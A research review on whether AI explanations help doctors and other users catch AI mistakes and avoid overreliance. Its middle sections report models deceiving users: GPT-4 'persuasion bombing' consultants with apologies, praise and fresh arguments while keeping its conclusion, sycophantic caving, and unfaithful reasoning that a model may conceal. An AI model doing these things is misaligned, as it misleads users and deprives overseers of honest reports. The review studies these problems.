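If predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 76% with them, the explanations have removed 6 of the 30 percentage points of error, which gives a score of 20%. Mayne and colleagues found scores from 11% to 37% on 7,000 pairs of profiles, including cases of heart disease, diabetes and breast cancer. A model's own explanations also helped predictors more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests the explanations contain some information about how the model decides.

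Roughly 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors were wrong after reading them. The rate was 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, on the principle that it should not actively intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

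These results are compatible with the hint tests, since an explanation can mention several real influences and leave out the one that matters in a particular case. The predictors were AI models, so the results don't show that a doctor would learn as much from the same text.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a language model can give different answers and explanations when asked the same question twice, so one run is weak evidence of how it normally reasons. Asking for an explanation can also make its answers worse. A hospital that tests a model's accuracy without explanations and then switches them on may be using a slightly different system from the one it tested.

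### Asking the model to defend itself

A user who doubts an explanation can ask the model to justify it. Kate Kellogg of MIT and colleagues studied this in *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, using conversations between GPT-4 and Boston Consulting Group consultants who had to recommend which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. Walsh reports in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* that the researchers analysed 4,339 prompts from 72 consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's output. Stackpole (2026) gives the number of consultants as 244 in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, which may include people who didn't challenge the model.

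When consultants questioned one of GPT-4's recommendations, it tended to produce more figures and arguments for it. If they persisted, it apologised, praised their input and promised to be thorough, but kept its original conclusion. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". A consultant might take the apology and new calculations as a sign that the model had checked its work, when it had only written another defence of its original answer.

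Downes (2026) objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and doubts that the business problem had a correct answer. Someone who believes in a recommendation might reasonably defend it against criticism. The doubt about a correct answer is the more damaging objection for a study of overreliance, because nobody can measure how often the model's defence led a consultant to accept a wrong recommendation without knowing which recommendations were wrong. Counting the model's rhetorical tactics doesn't show how often they worked, either.

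One of the researchers told Walsh that the findings compromise the whole idea of keeping a human in the loop. That claim goes well beyond the evidence, which concerns people who checked a model's answers using its own replies. A consultant who recalculated the figures in a spreadsheet would have had evidence that GPT-4 couldn't influence.

Models can also abandon right answers when a user questions them. Training on human feedback may encourage this by teaching them to agree with the user, a tendency known as sycophancy. Whether a model usually stands firm or usually gives in, its response to a challenge reveals little about whether an answer is right unless it is more likely to withdraw wrong answers than right ones. If it stands by 90% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones, for example, the user learns nothing when it stands firm.

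### What developers ask of their models

Developers have written some of these goals into the documents that describe how their models should behave. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, and wants the model's reasoning to reflect the real basis for its behaviour. In its Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to express uncertainty when it could affect a user's decision.

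Both companies have found it hard to measure whether models comply. Mayne and colleagues note that Anthropic acknowledged, in its 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, that it had no viable dedicated test of whether the model's reasoning was faithful. Anthropic has since published scores for unfaithful reasoning. Davies and Bearman, who reviewed developers' disclosures up to mid-October 2026, report that these scores show unfaithful reasoning in every recent model, though less in the more powerful ones.

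By contrast, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, reasoned less faithfully than an earlier model in some scenarios. The new model could also do many more tasks without writing a chain of thought, and was better at controlling what its chain of thought contained. Better control makes it easier for a model to hide its reasons, though it doesn't prove that the model does so. Google DeepMind described the reasoning of its Gemini 4 Argon model as readable and informative, but its safety reports don't systematically include results from faithfulness tests.

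No leading developer publishes a full set of faithfulness tests, and developers' methods differ too much for a hospital to compare their models. Davies and Bearman want developers to report several kinds of test for each major release, because a hint test can miss other kinds of unfaithful reasoning. Their main concern is whether overseers can detect an AI agent's harmful plans. Good results on every test they propose would not show that a doctor who read the model's explanation would notice a wrong diagnosis.

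## When does an explanation help people catch an AI's mistake?

An explanation is most likely to help people catch an AI's mistake when it reduces the time and effort they need to check the answer. A fluent argument that doesn't make checking easier leaves a busy reader to judge the answer by how convincing it sounds.

### The argument from verification

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, consider someone who makes the final decision on a single case with advice from an AI. They ask when the two together will do better than either would alone, and argue as follows:

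1. To do better than both, the person has to accept the AI's right answers and reject its wrong ones. Someone who can't tell them apart can only trust the AI throughout or ignore it.
2. An explanation helps with this only if it lets the person verify the answer, and with less work than solving the problem from scratch.
3. Most explanations describe how the AI reached its answer, for example by listing the measurements that influenced it most. This rarely establishes whether the answer is right.
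4. On many tasks, nobody can verify the answer when the decision is due. No explanation can prove that a prisoner will reoffend after release.

They conclude that explanations will rarely make a person and an AI better together than the better of the two alone.

The third premise has exceptions. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer and highlights something outside the lung, a radiologist has good reason to doubt it. But a bad explanation can come with a correct answer, as in the X-ray experiment. And a radiologist who doubts the AI still has to read the scan from scratch.

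As evidence, Fok and Weld list 29 results from published experiments. In the five where they judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, people who saw the AI's advice with an explanation outperformed both the AI and people working alone. In 21 of the other 24, they didn't outperform both. In the remaining three they did, but so did people who saw only the AI's answer and a confidence score. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results were known.

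### A maze and a diagnosis

Suppose an AI reports that there is a way through a large maze. Without an explanation, a person can check this only by solving the maze. If the AI draws its path, anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. The work of checking depends on the length of the path, not the number of dead ends in the maze.

Even here, a drawn path can show that there is a way through the maze, but not that there is none. If the line crosses a wall, that route fails, but another might exist. If the AI reports that there is no way through, it has no path to draw. A path to one exit also doesn't show which of three exits is nearest. Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest path to each.

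Suppose an AI diagnoses appendicitis and lists pain in the lower right abdomen, nausea and a mild fever as its reasons. A doctor can confirm all three in a minute, but that doesn't confirm the diagnosis, because a ruptured ovarian cyst can cause the same symptoms. Finding no fever wouldn't rule out appendicitis either.

Confirming a finding helps more when that finding would be rare if the diagnosis were wrong. Suppose the doctor initially puts the chance of appendicitis at 50%, and all three symptoms occur in 80% of patients with appendicitis and 40% of similar patients without it. Confirming the symptoms doubles the odds and raises the chance to 67%. Suppose instead that the AI points to a swollen appendix on a scan, which occurs in 95% of patients with appendicitis and 5% of the others. Confirming this raises the odds 19-fold and the chance to 95%, so this explanation is almost as useful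 for checking the AI's answer as a path drawn through a maze.

Fok and Weld argue that when someone has to decide a single case, being able to check the AI's answer matters more than knowing whether the explanation shows how the AI reached it. A doctor who can see the swollen appendix, for instance, has little need to know whether the AI used it. The referral letter in the earlier example caused trouble because the doctor took the AI's agreement as evidence. Doctors are less tempted to do that when they can see the finding for themselves.

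How much effort verification takes also depends on the reader. Fok and Weld draw on research into groups solving mathematical puzzles, where one member with the right answer is enough if that member can demonstrate it to the others and they know enough to recognise a correct solution. Most patients, unlike a surgeon, can't recognise a swollen appendix on a scan.

Fok and Weld's second premise is probably too strict. *Explanations are a Means to an End* argues that an explanation can help without directly revealing the answer, by drawing attention to information people would otherwise overlook or misuse. Its reanalysis of experiments on deceptive texts found such a benefit. But it also cites a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions in which explanations brought no significant improvement, so these benefits seem uncommon.

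### When is checking worth the effort?

An explanation that people could check is no use if they don't check it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is partly a choice, in which people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the benefit of getting it right. A simple formula captures the idea. Checking is worthwhile if

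q·d·B > c

where q is the chance that the AI is wrong, d the chance that a check will reveal the error and lead to the right answer, B the benefit of correcting it, and c the verification cost. People don't calculate this, but on this account they behave roughly as if they did.

A good explanation reduces the effort of checking the AI's answer or makes a check more likely to catch a mistake. But if the same explanation is also persuasive, it can make readers think a mistake is less likely, so checking seems less worthwhile.

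Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with 731 online participants, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze 10, 25 or 50 squares across. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's path, which ran through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

When no path was highlighted, people accepted more wrong suggestions on medium mazes than on easy ones. Highlighting the path reduced overreliance on the hardest mazes but made no clear difference on the easy or medium ones. This fits the model, since following a highlighted path saves little effort in a maze that someone can solve at a glance.

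**Explanation difficulty.** Other participants saw the same path written out as a list of moves ("left, up, right, up"). They accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the path highlighted, and about as many as people who saw no path at all. They could have found the error by tracing the written path through the maze, but that took too much work.

In an exploratory test, the explanation made errors obvious by turning the path blue beyond the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. However, a program that can do this has already detected the mistake and could simply have the AI try again. In real systems, people most need explanations for the errors that no program has detected.

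People accepted fewer of an AI's wrong suggestions on the hardest mazes when they were paid more for right answers. The 114 participants earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each right answer. If an AI is wrong one time in five, a person who checks every suggestion and always finds the right exit earns an average of 0.2 cents more per maze at the lower rate, and 10 cents more at the higher rate, than a person who accepts every suggestion.

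In a final experiment, 76 people chose between working with an explanation and earning more without one. They gave up about 19 more credits out of 100 for a highlighted path than for a written one, and about 17 more for a highlighted path in a medium maze than in an easy one. People evidently valued the explanations that saved them more work. This is more encouraging than the earlier findings that people often preferred the explanations that misled them.

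Conditions in these experiments were ideal for explanations to help people catch mistakes. The path was always valid when the AI was right and visibly broken when it was wrong. The mazes also required no expertise, and some people enjoyed them. In medicine, by contrast, the explanation of a wrong diagnosis can be true in every detail.

An explanation's format can matter for more realistic reasoning too. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Nguyen (2025) reports that people found 73.5% of the errors in a language model's mathematical reasoning when they read it as ordinary step-by-step text, and 85.6% when they could explore it as an interactive graph.

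In this model, an accurate AI's rare errors are hard to catch partly because a low q makes each check less worthwhile. Higher stakes raise B, but in a hospital the patient gets most of the benefit while the doctor does the checking. A tired doctor with a full waiting room may skip a check that would be well worth making for the patient.

### Two kinds of hard case

The maze results suggest that explanations help most on hard problems. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues found the reverse in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (2024). They asked 200 people to read short biographies and choose each person's profession from five options, such as physician, surgeon and psychologist. An AI suggested an answer and was right in 14 of 19 cases. About half the participants also saw the words that had most influenced the AI's suggestion.

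The researchers measured difficulty by how much people agreed on a biography's profession without the AI. A biography was easy if more than 80% chose the same profession and hard if fewer than 60% did. Highlighted words made people less likely to accept the AI's mistakes on easy biographies. The benefit shrank as the biographies became harder, and on the hardest ones people accepted slightly more mistakes with the highlights than without.

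The evidence for this pattern is modest. The effect of the highlights on agreement with wrong answers changed significantly with difficulty (p = .039), but the two groups did not differ significantly on the easy, medium or hard biographies taken separately. Only 14 biographies came with wrong advice. Even on the easy ones, people with highlights chose the AI's wrong answer more often than people without AI.

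Zhang and colleagues reconcile their result with the maze experiments by pointing out that the tasks were hard in different ways. A big maze takes a lot of work to solve, but it has one clear solution that anyone can confirm. A hard biography takes no longer to read than an easy one, but it fits more than one profession. Highlighting the word "patients", for example, doesn't help a reader decide whether the person is a physician or a surgeon.

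In safety-critical work, some AI answers are much quicker to check than others. Suppose a pharmacist has to check a patient's 20 medicines for dangerous interactions. Checking all 190 possible pairs would take 95 minutes at 30 seconds each. If an AI names one pair, the pharmacist can look it up in 30 seconds. This is similar to checking a path drawn through a maze, including the limitation that only a positive answer is quick to check. If the AI reports no interactions, confirming that still takes 95 minutes.

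A radiologist can immediately find a faint shadow on a scan, but deciding whether it is cancer is hard. An explanation that points to the shadow saves no work, and its description of the shadow may fit both cancer and a harmless scar. Doctors are likely to want help most with cases like this, but the explanation does little to help them check the AI's answer. They could spot a mistake on an easy scan, where they would have little need for the AI's advice.

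Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI systems could help with ambiguous cases by supplying evidence that experts already know how to judge. Their examples include references to the medical literature and the diagrams cardiologists commonly use to show how the loudness of a heart murmur changes. An earlier scan showing that the faint shadow hasn't grown in five years would be much more useful than a paragraph about its edges.

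### Sources and contradictions

Sources can make an answer easier to check, but only for people who read them. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 people difficult yes/no questions, along with answers from a fictitious AI called Theta that was right half the time. The answers came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

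| Share who agreed with the AI | Neither | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| AI wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. With sources alone, people agreed more often with right answers and less often with wrong ones, which is what a useful aid should achieve. When people saw both explanations and sources, they agreed with wrong answers almost as often as when they saw neither. Overreliance was high throughout because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.

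Whether to add an explanation to the sources depends on how often the AI is right. Adding one raised people's agreement with right answers by 6.5 percentage points and with wrong answers by 8.7. Based on these figures, an explanation would improve average accuracy if the AI were right more than about 57% of the time. If accepting a wrong answer were five times as harmful as rejecting a right one, the AI would have to be right more than about 87% of the time for the explanation to do more good than harm.

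Of the 308 participants, 189 didn't open a single source. When the AI was wrong, people who opened at least one source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who were offered sources but opened none. Participants chose whether to look, so the more careful ones may account for some of that gap. The sources were real and mostly accurate, which isn't always true of those that language models provide.

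Links can make an answer look well supported even if nobody opens them, and some participants wrote that the mere presence of sources made Theta more credible. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) takes the experiment as evidence that features that make checking easier work differently from those that add apparent authority. The second kind can also mislead experts. *VArify* (2026), which describes a tool for checking AI answers in food science, cites a study in which specialists in knowledge graphs (databases of linked facts) trusted wrong answers too much when the answers came with helpful-looking diagrams of the evidence.

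Whether an explanation helps also depends on the kind of answer. In an example from Fok and Weld, an AI names Albert Einstein's birthplace and shows the sentence in a trusted source that confirms it. A single sentence can't confirm a summary, because the reader also has to know what the summary left out. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that retrieved passages or AI explanations helped people check answers more efficiently than searching the full document, without making them less accurate overall. But for lists and summaries, people were somewhat less accurate with either aid than with the full document, and they relied on the AI more when they had its explanation.

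Contradictions are even easier to check, because readers don't need to look beyond the text. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers in the experiment by Kim and colleagues contradicted themselves. In one case, the AI answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at just under half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones.

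The researchers hadn't assigned the contradictions at random, so the three questions may have differed in other ways. The 69.7% figure is more worrying, because most people accepted the answer even though the explanations contradicted themselves. Inconsistency may also become a less useful warning sign as models improve. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, training on human approval made arguments for wrong answers more consistent.

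### Text or probabilities?

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* tested whether showing people the AI's probability for each possible answer helps more than a text explanation. In one experiment, 100 students worked on ten visual puzzles, each a grid of shapes with one panel missing. The AI was right on six. When it was wrong, students who saw the probabilities found the right answer 37.5% of the time, compared with 16.2% for students who saw a text explanation.

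According to the August 2026 revision of the paper, the differences between the kinds of support were not statistically significant (p = .055), so the evidence against text is weaker than it looks. Each group had only 20 students, so the percentages represent 13 and 30 corrected errors out of 80. The text and the probabilities also came from different AI models, which made their mistakes on different puzzles.

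Text did better in a second experiment. Eighty students answered ten logic questions from the Law School Admission Test, again with an AI that was right on six of them.

| What students saw | Right advice accepted | AI errors corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer with probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer with expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
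| Answer with AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students with the AI's explanations were more accurate than the AI itself, which was right 60% of the time. This is one of the clearest cases of written explanations helping people both accept right advice and correct wrong advice, although the students still failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

The researchers suggest that written explanations suit a verbal problem better than a visual one. The probabilities were also less informative here, because the AI was often very confident when it was wrong. Another possible reason is that the researchers asked the model for a sentence or two on every answer option, so students could compare the arguments instead of reading a case for one answer. Fok and Weld proposed a similar display for the maze with three exits, with a path drawn to each.

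Covering several options doesn't always help, since radiologists in the study by Spitzer and colleagues did worst with a ranked list of five diagnoses. That list sometimes left out the right diagnosis, whereas the exam options always included the right answer, and a student could test each argument against the question. No experiment has compared an argument for one answer with arguments for all of them while keeping everything else the same.

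### Can developers make explanations easier to check?

A more accurate model doesn't necessarily write explanations that are easier to check. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured how well readers could tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones after seeing its reasons. Their score gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, so a reader can't do well by accepting everything from a model that is usually right. The most accurate of the seven models tended to score among the lowest.

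These scores came from three AI models acting as readers, but the researchers also tested 19 students on competition maths problems. The students correctly judged 83.6% of answers when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the reasoning. They were good enough at maths to check the answers themselves, so they learned little from the reasoning.

Adding new information to an explanation improved the scores, but changing its style or stated confidence didn't. For maths, Zhu and colleagues had the model compare its solution with other attempts at the same problem and point out where they disagreed. For factual questions, they added the results of an outside fact-check.

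Developers can also train explanations on how people respond to them. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people judged whether a person or an AI had written a text. With no explanation, they recognised 45.4% of the AI-written texts. Explanations trained on real people's decisions increased this share, and none of the five other kinds of explanation raised it above 50%. Like other methods that reward correct judgements, this one needs training cases with known answers.

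### Explanations for learning, appeals and audits

Fok and Weld limit their argument to decisions about single cases, and agree that catching mistakes is only one reason to explain an AI's answers. They think explanations may be better suited to finding faults in a model, checking that it complies with rules, and teaching people patterns the AI has discovered.

A hospital might refuse a patient a place on a transplant list because its software wrongly recorded them as a heavy drinker. An explanation that includes this factor gives the patient grounds to appeal, even though it can't show who should get the organ. But the explanation must be faithful, meaning that it gives the software's real reason. If it gives the patient's age instead, the patient will challenge the wrong thing.

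An auditor also needs faithful explanations, but can take weeks over them and compare hundreds of cases. One saliency map that highlights the corner of an X-ray might be a fluke, but 200 would show that the model is responding to the scanner's mark. Even then, explanations don't guarantee that people will understand a model. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), 23 participants learned to predict at least 16 of an AI's 20 decisions, but only 12 of the 23 could correctly name the pattern it used.

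Explanations might also help people learn. A junior radiologist who studies cases explained by an AI might read later scans better without help. To test this, researchers would have to measure performance after taking the AI away, because people who can still see its advice may be more accurate only because they are copying it.

A hospital has good reasons to send saliency maps to its auditors, give patients the reasons for a decision they want to appeal, and use explained cases in training, but none of these uses requires a doctor to read an explanation while making a diagnosis. If the hospital also shows an explanation beside the AI's advice during a diagnosis, it will affect whether the doctor accepts that advice, whatever its intended purpose. The hospital should therefore test whether doctors catch more of the AI's errors with the explanation than without it.

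## Which interfaces and working procedures reduce overreliance?

Designers have tried to get people to check an AI's advice by changing when the advice appears, what comes with it and what people gain from checking it. Several of these changes reduce overreliance, but most of them take time or make people reject more of the AI's correct answers.

### Making people think before they accept advice

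Doctors already use cognitive forcing to guard against their own mistakes, for example in "diagnostic time-outs", when they stop to consider what else might be wrong with a patient. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three forms of cognitive forcing with AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. For each of a series of meal photographs, 199 online participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement with less carbohydrate but a similar flavour. A simulated AI found the right ingredient 75% of the time and gave reasons for its suggested replacements.

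- **Decide first:** people answered alone, then saw the advice and could change their answer.
- **Wait:** a message said for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image, and then the advice appeared.
- **Ask for the advice:** people saw it only if they clicked a button.

Other participants had no AI or saw the explained advice immediately.

| Finding the ingredient | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
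|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct across all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance by a quarter, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those without AI. Their average accuracy hardly changed, which implies that it fell from about 72% to 67% on meals where the AI was right.

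The three designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show which works best. When the researchers also counted the choice of replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance. Because everyone who received AI advice also saw an explanation, the results don't show whether the explanations helped.

People rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. They also trusted and liked them slightly less on average, though those differences could be due to chance. People who trusted or liked a system more did worse when the AI was wrong. A hospital that lets staff choose the design they like best could therefore end up with one where they miss more of the AI's errors.

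None of the three designs in this experiment required people to consider why the AI might be wrong, so the results are not evidence for adding such a question. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) incorrectly says that the experiment did require this.

### Does cognitive forcing work only for people who enjoy thinking?

Buçinca and colleagues also measured need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Among people above the median, cognitive forcing reduced overreliance from 77% to 57%. Among the rest, overreliance fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. The researchers concluded that cognitive forcing mainly helps people who enjoy thinking hard and could widen the gap between them and others.

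The evidence for a gap between high and low scorers is weaker than that conclusion suggests. When the AI was wrong, the success rate for finding the ingredient rose from 8% to 29% among high scorers and from 9% to 26% among low scorers. The groups differed more when the replacement also had to be right, but few people in either group managed that. High scorers were also the ones who clearly trusted and liked the forcing designs less.

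Cau and Spano (2025) later tested the same trait in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* by reanalysing two experiments on loan applications and job candidates. They compared feature weights for a single case with rules or summaries of how the AI worked in general. When the AI was wrong and reported low confidence, feature weights reduced overreliance from about 28% to 11% among people who scored low on the trait but raised it from 17% to about 24% among those who scored high.

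That result comes from only 133 decisions, and the percentages are hard to reconcile with the paper's regression, which implies rates of 62% to 81% for the hiring decisions. It is also about the type of explanation, not cognitive forcing. But it is evidence against the idea that people who enjoy thinking are safe with any explanation, and hospitals have little reason to screen staff for this trait.

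### Should doctors decide before they see the advice?

Asking doctors to decide before seeing the AI's advice makes sense if early advice narrows what they look for, as it seemed to do for the pilots who received a suggested route. Xu and colleagues tested the order of advice in skin diagnosis and found weak, inconclusive support for this approach.

A drawback of having people commit to an answer before they see the AI's is that they may then defend their own. Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, in *Calibrating Reliance*, treat both underreliance and overreliance as barriers to using AI for second opinions.

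Early advice can also help. In a randomised trial with computer-simulated patients, Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2014), in *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, found that general practitioners diagnosed more accurately when they received suggestions early. Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues (2017), in *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system*, write that such software is based on the idea that an accurate diagnosis depends heavily on the first diagnoses a doctor considers.

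*Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting* describes how doctors used diagnostic software with actors playing patients. The doctor entered the patient's main complaint, and the software listed diagnoses relevant to someone of that age and sex. The doctor then questioned the patient and ordered tests. A list shown before anyone has examined the evidence can remind the doctor of a disease to look for without indicating whether the patient has it.

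The two approaches guard against different mistakes. An early list suits general practice better because a doctor who hears that a patient is tired may never think of a rare hormone disorder, and the list could bring it to mind. Deciding first is better for a radiologist asked whether a lung has collapsed. The radiologist already knows what to look for, so an early "no" from the AI can only add to or distort what the image shows.

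Patients seem to prefer that doctors decide before consulting AI. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* reports two experiments with written scenarios. In one, people's aversion to diagnostic AI disappeared when the doctor looked at its output only after making an independent assessment. Participants saw this order as protection against the AI's mistakes.

### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

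*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) summarises Miller's 2023 proposal for "evaluative AI", in which systems give evidence for and against each possible answer instead of recommending a single one. An AI used to assess chest pain might list the findings for and against a heart attack, then do the same for a blood clot in the lung, without recommending a diagnosis that the doctor could copy.

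Results with related designs are mixed. Students did well on a law exam when shown reasons for every option, but radiologists did badly with a ranked list. That list still put one answer first, so it did not fully test Miller's idea.

Warren and colleagues showed people an AI's verdicts and made the evidence easy to reach. They gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, including one that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it takes to build. The AI judged each claim true or false, stated its certainty and was wrong half the time. On the same screen, people could click to open two documents the AI had used.

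One group also read reasons for the verdict, another read reasons for the AI's certainty or doubt, and a third got no explanation. For each claim, people had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the AI's answer or do more research.

| | Reasons for verdict | Reasons for certainty | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers used | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Wrong answers used | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
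| Share of people who opened every document | 57% | 55% | 83% |

All but three of the 208 people opened at least one document. In the earlier experiment with clickable sources, most people opened none, perhaps because following a link takes more effort than opening a box on the same screen.

The type of explanation did not significantly change how often people used the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. Warren and colleagues take this as a sign that explanations need not cause overreliance when people also have the evidence. But each person saw only four wrong answers, so the experiment could have missed a difference of several percentage points. People given explanations also read less of the evidence, which would be dangerous if an explanation left out a document that contradicted it.

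Because every group had the evidence, the experiment can't show how much the evidence reduced overreliance. People could also choose to do more research instead of accepting an answer, even if they didn't know the right one. A doctor treating an emergency may not have that option.

The researchers hid the sources' names, and some participants judged a document's credibility by whether it contained statistics. Evidence can therefore also persuade people by its appearance. When the first pilot participants had unlimited time to judge whether claims were true, they often focused on the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers changed the task to make people pay attention to the AI, but the original behaviour might be desirable in a hospital if staff had time for it.

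An AI can also flag a decision as important without recommending anything. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, describes a chess study in which such flags gave expert players more than 70% of the benefit of being told what to do. Novices gained less, since knowing that a move matters doesn't help much if they can't work out which move to make. Players also performed worse after following the AI's recommendations, which is a problem for any doctor who has to continue a treatment they would not have chosen.

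### Telling people how reliable the AI is

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026) argues that clinicians need to know how well an AI has done on past cases similar to the current one. It draws on an experiment with 272 people, apparently the one Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) report in detail in *Beyond Predictions*.

The participants were members of the public, not physicians. They saw details such as a person's age, education and working hours, and judged whether that person earned more than $80,000 a year. Each participant made 40 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right. The AI was right 80% of the time.

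| What people saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's answer | 79.0% |
| Answer and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Answer and confidence in this case | 82.5% |
| Answer, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

The researchers found similar cases by training a second, simpler model to predict where the AI would fail and using it to sort people into groups. The screen might then show that the AI had been right for 82.5% of similar people.

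Telling people the AI's overall accuracy made them follow it more often but did not significantly improve their decisions. Showing its accuracy on similar cases improved decisions compared with having no AI, but so did showing an ordinary confidence score. The paper doesn't test whether either improved decisions significantly more than showing the AI's answer alone, which is the comparison a hospital would need.

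*Beyond Confidence Scores* says that information about similar cases was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The detailed results from Behzad and colleagues don't support this. They deliberately chose the AI's eight errors so that its confidence and its record on similar cases were low for four and misleadingly high for the other four. The regression gives these estimates for a 37-year-old who got eight of ten practice questions right:

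| Wrong advice followed | AI's answer only | With confidence | With accuracy on similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability figure was low | 61% | 49% | 47% |
| Reliability figure was high | 85% | 94% | 91% |

Confidence scores and accuracy on similar cases both helped people reject errors that came with a low figure, but made the other errors more persuasive. When the AI was confidently wrong, showing its accuracy on similar cases did slightly less harm than showing a confidence score, but the difference was not significant. By these estimates, showing accuracy on similar cases would reduce overreliance only if at least about a third of the AI's errors came with a low figure.

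A hospital can check this before it displays any figures, by looking at those that would have accompanied the AI's past mistakes. But the hospital needs many past cases with confirmed outcomes, and it will have the fewest for rare diseases.

Telling people an AI's overall accuracy can help. In *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (2022), people judged whether faces were real or computer-generated, and did better when they were told the AI's true accuracy than when they had to work it out. But they still relied on the AI too little. With an AI they knew was 90% accurate, they were right only 65% of the time.

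### Disclaimers and highlighted doubts

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three easy-to-implement changes to a language model's advice. The 400 participants answered two difficult law exam questions and estimated the number of beans or sweets in two jars. They answered alone first, then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. On the exam questions, the advice was as likely to be wrong as right.

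One group saw ordinary advice with an explanation. Another saw the same text with a reminder to verify it. A third saw red highlighting on words the model had given a low probability. The fourth got the reasoning without the final answer and had to draw their own conclusion from it.

| Exam questions | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 44% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 56% |
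| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Final answer withheld | 58% | 63% |

These figures cover only cases in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's advice. Withholding the answer and highlighting both significantly reduced overreliance. They also seemed to increase underreliance, though not significantly. If the figures are right, highlighting improves average accuracy in these disagreements only when the AI is right less than about 56% of the time, and withholding the answer improves it only when the AI is right less than about 70% of the time.

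The reminder was the only change that significantly improved the researchers' main score, which is the share of right advice people accepted divided by the share of wrong advice they accepted. That score can be misleading, because someone who accepted 3% of right advice and 1% of wrong advice would score higher than any group in the experiment while getting almost no benefit from the AI.

The reminder's success may also be due to chance. It didn't improve this score for the jars, and the researchers made 36 comparisons of this kind, about two of which would probably be significant by chance alone. In the flight experiment, the word "Verify" beside every instruction made no difference. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a constant disclaimer, and each of their participants saw the reminder only four times.

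A disclaimer adds almost no work, but the other changes slowed people down. In the jar task, people who had to calculate the AI's answer spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they spent on their first attempt, as people who saw the answer directly. Many ignored the advice altogether. People who saw highlighting rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful.

### What people gain by reading the explanation

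People may avoid an explanation because it could tell them something they don't want to know. In *Employees Aren’t Questioning AI Advice Enough*, Rand (2026) describes an experiment by Chan in which 2,512 people reviewed pairs of requests for $10,000 loans. An AI rated one borrower in each pair as low risk and the other as high risk. Participants could choose whether to see the reasons, which might show that race or gender had affected the rating.

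*Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the AI's predictions but only about 45% chose to see its explanations. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to look at the prediction and less likely to look at the explanation. In one version that drew attention to fairness, they were about ten percentage points more likely to skip the explanation than participants whose pay didn't depend on the outcome.

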